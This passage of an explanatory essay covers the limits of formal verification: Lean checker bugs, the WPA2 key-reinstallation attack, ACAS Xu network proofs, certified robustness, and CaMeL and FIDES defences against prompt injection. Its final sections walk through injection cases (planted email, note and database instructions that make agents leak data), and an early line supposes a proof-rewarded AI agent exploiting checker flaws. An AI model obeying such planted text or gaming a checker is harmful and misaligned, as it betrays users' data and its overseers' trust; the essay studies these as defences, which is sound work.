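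*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026 by the security company Trail of Bits, presents another false proof, this one caused by a fault outside Lean's kernel. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster but adds the compiler to the trusted base. For certain extreme inputs, the compiled version of one text-handling function returned a different result from the one its logical definition required. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the assumptions behind the theorem did show the reliance on compiled code. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch after five days.

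Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, which checked the seL4 proofs. The seL4 team had no wish to deceive the checker, but an AI agent rewarded for every accepted proof may come to exploit such flaws. A faulty checker is still relatively easy to recover from, because developers can fix it and recheck the old proofs, which takes only computer time.

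### Wi-Fi keys that stayed secret

Even a flawless proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong property. WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and that each side is really communicating with the other.

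In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of a phone's encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. The phone starts using the encryption key when it receives the third message of the connection handshake. Because radio messages get lost, the standard lets the router resend that message. When the phone received it again, it reinstalled the same key and reset its packet counter.

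The counter matters because WPA2 combines it with the key to produce a stream of bits, k, and encrypts a message p as c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the counter repeats under the same key, so does k, and two encrypted messages reveal how the originals are related:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An eavesdropper who can guess p₁ can work out p₂ without learning the key. The key was still secret and the two sides had correctly identified each other, so both proved properties held. But the proofs did not model when a device installs the key. Users needed their messages to stay private, which required more than a secret key. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the theorems did not entail the requirement R.

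The remedy was to stop devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger included the counters and the installation step in a new model and proved that the corrected protocol resists these attacks. The methods could prove the right property once people knew to check for it. But repeated counters are still easy to overlook. In 2026 Symbolic Software found that an encryption library from the makers of libcrux would reset its counter to zero after about 4.3 billion messages.

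### When AI also writes the specification

Experts stated the WPA2 properties, but AI agents increasingly write both the program and the theorems about it, and they often get the theorems wrong. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) measured this on 189 programming tasks in Lean. It compared each specification a model wrote with one prepared by people, to check whether the model's version accepted wrong results or rejected right ones. The best model avoided both errors in only about half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the error rate is probably lower now.

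A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns* contains an example, a lemma perhaps meant as a step towards something stronger. As printed, the lemma requires that the bits of a compressed file consist of some content followed by fewer than eight bits of padding. Any file meets this condition, because all of its bits can count as content and none as padding. Lean's kernel would rightly accept a proof of the lemma, but the proof would establish nothing about the compressor.

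Computer Things describes a subtler version of this mistake in proofs of leftpad, a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved leftpad programs correct, but their theorems are about length as the programming language counts it. Some Hebrew letters carry marks that count as extra characters but take up no extra space on the screen, so the padded text comes out too short. The programmers wanted the text to look aligned, which depends even on the font.

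People who write a formal specification can at least test it. Senjak (2018), who wrote an earlier formal specification of DEFLATE, ran it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compressors. In *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the investment firm Paradigm describes a more competitive approach. It wrote a formal description of Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, and awards points to anyone who finds a case where the description differs from what the existing compiler does. It expects many such differences to remain. Such tests work only where there is a trusted program or a collection of examples to compare with.

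### Four gaps

The failures in these cases fall into four groups, which need different repairs:

| Gap | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing specification: nobody stated a property for that part | lean-zip's archive parser | State one and prove it |
| Wrong property: the theorem is true but is not what people needed | WPA2, leftpad | Find out what people need, then prove that |
| Faulty trusted base: something the proof relies on does not work | The Lean runtime, libcrux's substitute code | Correct it, or extend the proof to cover it |
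| Faulty checker: the software accepts an invalid proof | The Collatz "disproof" | Correct the checker and recheck old proofs |

Some failures fit more than one group. Computer Things describes published proofs of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, that treated whole numbers as unlimited in size. On a real machine, the sum of two large numbers can exceed what the hardware can store, and the search then fails. One could call this a wrong property or a false assumption about the machine.

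The gaps also differ in how long they can last. The Lean team repaired the Collatz bug within an hour of hearing about it. Twelve years passed between the WPA2 proofs and the attack by Vanhoef and Piessens. A better proof checker would not have shortened that time, because the theorems were true.

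## Aircraft collision avoidance: properties proved of a network and properties built into one

Programmers have a reason for each line of a kernel or a compression library, and a proof about the code can follow those reasons. The weights of a trained neural network have no such reasons behind them, so engineers have to either prove a property of the finished weights or choose an architecture that guarantees it. ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn, is small enough to illustrate both approaches.

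### Forty-five small networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X is a newer system meant to improve on it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a table of the best advice for each situation, weighing the risk of a collision against needless alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that imitate it and take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of an early prototype of these networks.

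The system has seven inputs. The "ownship" is the aircraft that carries it, and the "intruder" is the other one.

- ρ: the distance between the two aircraft, in feet
- θ: the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ: the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int: the two speeds, in feet per second
- τ: the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, in seconds
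- the previous advisory

The output is a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and each network takes the other five inputs. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

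One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In full:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

They proved this for 42 of the networks. They left out the three used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

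The formula covers fewer cases than the sentence it came from. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 is as close to head-on as one with ψ = 3.12, but the formula leaves it out. Another property was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably, since they have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Checking a third property revealed a real fault, an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

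### Cases and bounds

A verifier proves a property by searching for an input that breaks it and showing that there is none. The ReLUs make this search hard because each unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could do the search. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

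Verifiers avoid most of these cases by working out bounds. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units, and the output

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Interval arithmetic passes a range through the network instead of a number. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.5, and the sum lies between 0 and 1. This bound is sound, meaning that it never excludes a value the network can produce, but it is too loose to prove the property, even though the property is true. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same x, so it allows both to reach 0.5 at once. That can't happen, since one needs x = 1 and the other x = 0. The actual value of y is the distance from x to 0.5, which is at most 0.5.

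Splitting into cases recovers the lost information. If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. If x ≤ 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5, so again y ≤ 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Often a better bound makes the split unnecessary. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.25. Applying this to both units and keeping x in the formulas gives

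y ≤ 0.5x + (0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.5

The x cancels, and the bound is exact. On larger networks, linear bounds are rarely exact, so verifiers split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, then bound each part again, repeating as needed.

Reluplex was an early method of this kind. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after five repairs to it have failed. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others. Checking the head-on property took about eight hours in total for the 42 networks. Checking a property about distant intruders took four and a half days for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. For speed, Katz and colleagues used floating-point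 arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and checked the accumulated error, but they say that this does not guarantee soundness.

### When the aircraft move

The head-on property describes a single run of a network, and whether the aircraft escapes depends on what happens afterwards. At the speeds in the formula, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, even the strongest turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. Aviation engineers count an approach within 500 feet horizontally, at the same altitude, as a near mid-air collision, so the turn comes far too late to prevent one. The property is a sensible check of the network's logic, but it doesn't ensure that the aircraft stay apart.

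In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R is that the aircraft stay apart, the domain assumptions D describe how aircraft move, and the ten properties are a partial specification S. The properties do not imply R, even together with a perfect D. Proving R requires analyzing the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the positions of the aircraft and the new positions become the network's next input.

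Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for every starting position and speed in the system's operating range. They made the task easier for ACAS Xu by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from all the positions that count as a near mid-air collision, computing where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeping only the positions from which the network would have issued the advisory in question. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If the aircraft got that far apart, they had found a path from a legitimate start to a near mid-air collision.

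To make verification manageable, the researchers rounded the positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so they could check the networks by running them on each one. Whenever they found a collision with rounded inputs, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

They found collisions in the original system within about a minute. In one, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might have prevented this. In another, the intruder was catching up from behind and the ownship was already moving clear of its path, but the system ordered a turn that brought it back. Without the system, there would have been no collision. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just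 as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Testing would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of random encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number developers had used to evaluate the original system. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but it took about 14 batches to find one when the aircraft were converging vertically. None of the random tests produced a collision as extreme as those the backward search found, such as one with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

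Bak and Tran did prove that a more limited system, with rounded inputs and the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, is safe at every one-second step. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the networks without rounding. They suggest that designers could keep the rounding in the real system, with a small loss in performance, because it makes a network of any size behave like a large lookup table.

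These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about a finished product. But they show that a proof about a component can establish little about the system around it. Katz and colleagues had already noted this, and hoped to combine their method with others to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

### The networks that verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the thirteen tools settled all 186 cases in the ACAS Xu benchmark within the limit of about two minutes per case. Each case pairs a property with a network, and the tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 cases include those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

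The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties, which concern small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values. Difficulty depends on a network's structure as well as its size. Two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights were much harder to verify, even though their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Transformers, which also underlie today's language models, multiply values from different parts of the input by each other, and simple linear bounds fit such products poorly. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 transformer cases. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200, but on other benchmarks it received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The transformer benchmark is a poor test of whether a tool reports false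 proofs, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

Verifiers are therefore part of the trusted base, and a less reliable part than Lean's kernel. The tool NeuralSAT received 94 penalties. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came second and received none. But no tool had to supply a proof that a small independent checker could confirm, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. Rounding also remains a problem, because the tools mostly treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks run on rounded numbers. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for this, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could accept both answers.

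The competition also includes closed-loop properties. In a benchmark called cersyve, the designers combined the controller and a model of the system's motion in a single network, so that an ordinary verifier could check whether the system stays within safe states. Three tools settled all twelve cases. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six physical state variables, and each proof relies on the model of the motion.

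A benchmark called safeNLP comes closest to language. One of its two small networks recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers took a question, produced variants with typing errors and different wording, and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains all of these lists. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Across both networks, the best tools proved 418 such properties and refuted 662. However, the box, rather than the meaning of the sentences, defines the property, so a refutation may rest on a point that matches no actual sentence, and a proof does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box.

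### Monotone networks

An architectural guarantee still holds after a network is retrained, whereas a verifier has to be run again each time. An architecture can guarantee monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. Databases need this when a network estimates how many records match a search, because widening the search can't reduce the number of matches. Trained networks are not automatically monotone. In the 2026 competition, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 cases of a new benchmark named monotonic_acasxu. The benchmark appears, from its name, to have tested the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, but the organisers have yet to publish its description.

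An architecture can enforce it by allowing only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. Let x ≤ x′ mean that no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of x′. A layer with weights W and constants b computes σ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function. If no entry of W is negative, then

(Wx′ + b) − (Wx + b) = W(x′ − x) ≥ 0

because the right-hand side only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers. Since σ never decreases, it preserves the order:

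σ(Wx + b) ≤ σ(Wx′ + b)

The next layer therefore also receives inputs in the right order, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the output. A designer can keep the weights non-negative by defining each one as v² and letting training adjust v, which makes the network monotone whatever value v takes.

The restriction also rules out some functions a designer might want. ReLU curves only upwards, and so does any sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights. A monotone network built from them could not learn a risk that rises steeply and then levels off. Designers can avoid this by using activation functions that themselves level off.

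### A distance within which the answer cannot change

Image classifiers can change their answer after a tiny alteration to the picture, and an attacker can search for such alterations. An architecture can limit this by limiting how fast the outputs can change. A network f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose f gives each class a score, class a has the highest score at x, and its lead over the runner-up is m, called the margin. We want to know how far x can move before another class b catches up.

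The lead of a over b is the difference f_a − f_b. When the scores move by a total distance d, this difference changes by at most √2·d. The worst case is that a falls by t while b rises by t. The scores have then moved a distance of √(t² + t²) = √2·t, and the lead has shrunk by 2t, which is √2 times as much. If the input moves by r, the scores move by at most L·r, so

lead after the change ≥ m − √2·L·r

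This is positive as long as

r < m / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With m = 1 and L = 1, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. No input change smaller than this can alter the answer, whatever method an attacker uses. Making all scores ten times larger leaves the radius unchanged, because m and L both grow tenfold.

Designers obtain a known L by limiting each layer, because the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has constant 1, and a weight matrix can be rescaled so that it never stretches a distance. Designers also have to compensate where the network branches. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which covers networks that label every pixel of an image, divides by √N where N outputs are joined side by side and by N where they are added. The product of the layers' constants is usually larger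 than the network's true constant, which is very hard to compute exactly. The certificate is still valid, but its radius is smaller than it could be. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gets tighter bounds by treating the network as a whole. This normally requires solving an optimisation problem that becomes unmanageable for large networks, so the paper replaces the problem with smaller, randomly chosen pieces.

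The bound L holds for any weights, but the margin m depends on the input and on what the network has learned. The architecture therefore guarantees that the formula for the radius is valid, and training determines whether the radius is large enough to be useful.

A radius of 0.71 also covers only small changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a single value to change by 0.71. If all 150,528 values of a VGG16 image change by the same amount, each can change by only 0.71/√150,528, or about 0.0018, which is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating the picture slightly or moving the object changes the pixels far more.

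### What certified robustness costs

Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same under any change within a given distance. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training such networks, notes that this figure is a lower limit on true robustness. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit, since a better attack may exist.

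Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks that their developers trained by recent methods to resist small changes and to be easy to verify. These are proofs about finished weights, not Lipschitz architectures, and the permitted change applies to each colour value separately. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The figures for the three narrower networks are:

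| Images and largest change per colour value | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Classifiers trained without regard to robustness label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network in the second row is well over a third less accurate because it must resist changes of eight brightness levels, which people would barely notice. Even then, the proof covers only about one image in three.

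Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 cases for the six networks, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, a total of nearly five weeks of computing. A wider version of the first network was more accurate on unchanged images, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, with 14.33% of cases undecided. Some of that difference may be due to the verifier rather than the network.

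Lipschitz networks avoid this work, because their certificate requires only one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. But they are less flexible. Designers have traditionally fixed L at 1, and *LiST* points out that this often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs. The networks have still grown quickly. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of weights, more than ten times the size of VGG16, and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly. It trains about as fast as its much smaller predecessors. This makes a built-in property much easier to scale than one that a verifier has to establish afterwards. But LipNeXt's certificates still concern distances between images, at radii of 36/255 and 1.

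### Mirror images and hard limits

Some symmetries are already built into ACAS Xu. Its inputs describe the intruder relative to the ownship, so whatever the network's weights, its advice cannot depend on whether the encounter takes place over land or sea, or on whether the ownship is flying north or east. These symmetries also let Bak and Tran simplify their proof by assuming that the intruder always flies due east.

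Designers could build in more. Feeding the network cos θ and sin θ instead of θ would remove the jump between −π and π, because both angles would produce the same input. They could also require mirror symmetry. If M reflects an encounter from left to right, and R swaps the scores for left and right turns, a mirror-symmetric network satisfies

f(Mx) = R f(x)

Mathematicians call such a function equivariant: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. The property survives stacking, so a network in which every layer is equivariant is equivariant as a whole. Image networks have long used layers that apply the same weights at every position, so that shifting the picture shifts the result. For a reflection there is an even simpler method. Take any network h and define

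f(x) = ½ [h(x) + R h(Mx)]

Replacing x with Mx exchanges the two terms, up to a swap of left and right, because reflecting twice restores the original input. So f is symmetric whatever h has learned. For ACAS Xu, the network for "previously weak left" would have to be the mirror image of the one for "previously weak right", and designers would need to train only 27 of the 45 networks.

But mirror symmetry may be the wrong property. With the angles encoded by cosine and sine, an exactly head-on encounter is its own mirror image. If the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", a symmetric network must give left and right turns the same score. Under the rules of the air, both aircraft should turn right, so that they move to opposite sides. A network whose architecture guarantees mirror symmetry can't learn this rule.

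Hard limits on the output are the easiest guarantee to add. Suppose a network proposes a turn rate u directly, and the aircraft must not turn faster than 3 degrees per second. A final step can replace u with the nearest permitted value:

P(u) = min(max(u, −3), 3)

A projection maps any proposed output to the closest point of a permitted set. This works for any set that designers can describe and search, including one that depends on the situation. Designers could enforce the head-on property this way too. A few lines of code could remove "clear of conflict" from the options whenever the inputs fall in the range that the formula gives. The property would then hold for any weights, with no need for Reluplex. Guaranteed Safe AI applies a similar idea to the actions of learning agents. In the head-on case, the system would choose the turn with the next-lowest score, which could be towards the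 intruder because the property doesn't exclude that.

### A system that never orders a turn

Each of these properties is a relation between inputs and outputs. Monotonicity, the Lipschitz bound and symmetry compare the outputs for two related inputs, while a projection restricts the output for a single input. Proving them doesn't require knowing what the numbers represent, which is why they can hold for any weights. For the same reason, a network that has these properties can still give bad advice.

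A network could ignore its inputs and always give "clear of conflict" a score of 0 and every turn a score of 1. It would be monotone, because changing an input never lowers a score. Its Lipschitz constant would be 0, so no disturbance to its inputs could change its answer. It would also be mirror-symmetric and never order a turn beyond the permitted rate. But it would not prevent any collisions. The head-on property excludes this network, but only because someone specified what the answer should be for the inputs that property covers.

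A specification can define correct answers only by reference to a standard outside the network. ACAS Xu is unusual in having such a standard, the original table, and a verifier could in principle check the networks against it throughout their input range. The table's advice depends on the designers' model of how aircraft fly and on how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one collision.

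## CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data in a language-model agent

An assistant that reads email can receive any text as input, and it has no table of correct answers like the one behind ACAS Xu. If it is an agent, a language model that can call tools such as a mail program or a payment service, its mistakes also have effects outside the conversation. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL, an architecture for such agents, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL restricts which text can determine what the agent does, but it doesn't ensure that the model answers well.

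### One stream of text

The software around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page the agent has fetched into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding. The word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context whether it belongs to a command. Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's authors, told Schmidt Sciences that an agent receives only text and has to work out which parts are instructions.

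An attacker can email the user a message that tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. Willison, the programmer who named this attack prompt injection, compares it to SQL injection in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes it.

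Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers this useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that training can never fully secure models that embed instructions and data in the same way, because a command can be paraphrased in endless ways and training covers only a finite number of them. Training has made recent models much harder to fool, but Willison points out that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, since attackers will look for the other 1%.

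### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023 that divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

The first model, the privileged one, sees this request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

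```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Each `ask_reader` line calls the second, quarantined model, which reads the notes and returns a value in the format the program specifies, such as an email address. This model has no access to tools, and its answers go into variables whose contents the privileged model does not see.

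An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities in CaMeL, but they describe data, unlike capabilities in seL4, which are permissions that a program holds. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so the interpreter treats `address` as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the call and the tags and allows or refuses the call. The policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If the recipient doesn't, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user.

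Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and adds a line telling the agent to email every file on the drive to an outsider. Even if this fools the quarantined model, it can only return a wrong name or address. The program has no line that sends the other files.

The attacker might instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the attacker. The CaMeL paper points out this flaw in Willison's pattern. CaMeL's policy catches the attack because the attacker is not among the people who may read the document.

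A third option is to change the document's name to that of an outdated price list that Bob is also allowed to read. Every check passes, and Bob gets the wrong file. A stricter policy could require the name to come from a trusted source, but it would block the user's request, which told the agent to take the name from the notes.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the property that defeats the first attack control-flow integrity. If p is the program that the privileged model wrote, then

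for all untrusted data d: running p on d produces only sequences of tool calls that p already allows for

This holds however the quarantined model was trained, much as seL4's isolation holds for any program in a partition. But untrusted data can still determine which branch of p the interpreter takes, so the protection depends on how many branches there are. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the privileged model, asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. With policies switched off, whoever wrote the file could then use any of the tools, even though control-flow integrity still held.

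### Safer agents that finish fewer tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack. Its designers planted hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The rival system completed 59, but four of the attacks succeeded against it. These figures come from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code, so CaMeL might do somewhat better if its own developers ran the test.

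The banking results of Garby and colleagues are similar, though. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 37.5% of tasks, about half as many as with policies off. Some of this loss would occur under any strict policy. Of the 21 Slack tasks, another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's developers say many of the tasks require information flows that no secure policy would allow.

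In the banking part, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack need a tool that the program has no reason to call for the user's task. Planning before reading is generally enough to stop those attacks. The other 47 could succeed within a reasonable plan, so the policies matter for them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. They used no policies, so their results measure the effect of the architecture alone. The table shows what share of 949 attacks succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL to groups of agents.

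| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low figure for Flash Lite probably reflects the model's limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. The zero for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL is more impressive, but it applies to a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every leading model they tried. CaMeL hardly changes the benchmark score for the strongest models, and the reason to use it with them is that its guarantee also covers attacks outside the benchmark.

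Stronger models also lose less performance with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the program before any data is read. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, for example, the right tool calls depend on what is on the list. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program continued because the privileged model, which would have detected the mismatch, had no access to the result. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

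### When one agent instructs another

When each agent used CaMeL, the few attacks that still worked all exploited the messages between agents. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a notification agent was to send the result. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

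The first two agents treated the records as untrusted and followed their programs. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent therefore wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

Each agent satisfied control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole did not. The assumption that the user's request is trustworthy, a domain assumption in Jackson and Zave's terms, was false for the third agent because its user was another agent. Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered AssetOpsBench scores by another 3.2 points on average.

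### Tracking where information goes

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method that operating-system and programming-language researchers have studied since the 1970s. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, states its rules more formally. Each piece of data x has a set of people who may read it and a set of people who could have written to it. When the agent combines x and y,

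readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. But anyone who could have changed either file could have influenced the summary.

Two policies then cover most cases. The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and it may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

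FIDES's main model chooses one step at a time, without needing a complete program in advance. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result is less trusted or more secret than the conversation so far. The main model can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about hidden text. The answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, which a policy may allow. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the AgentDojo attacks that its developers counted as within its scope. It also completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies when both used OpenAI's o1 model. Without policies, practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES.

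Costa and colleagues chose not to track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. CaMeL does try to track this, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Consider a program that should not reveal whether a bank balance exceeds a limit:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "rich")
```

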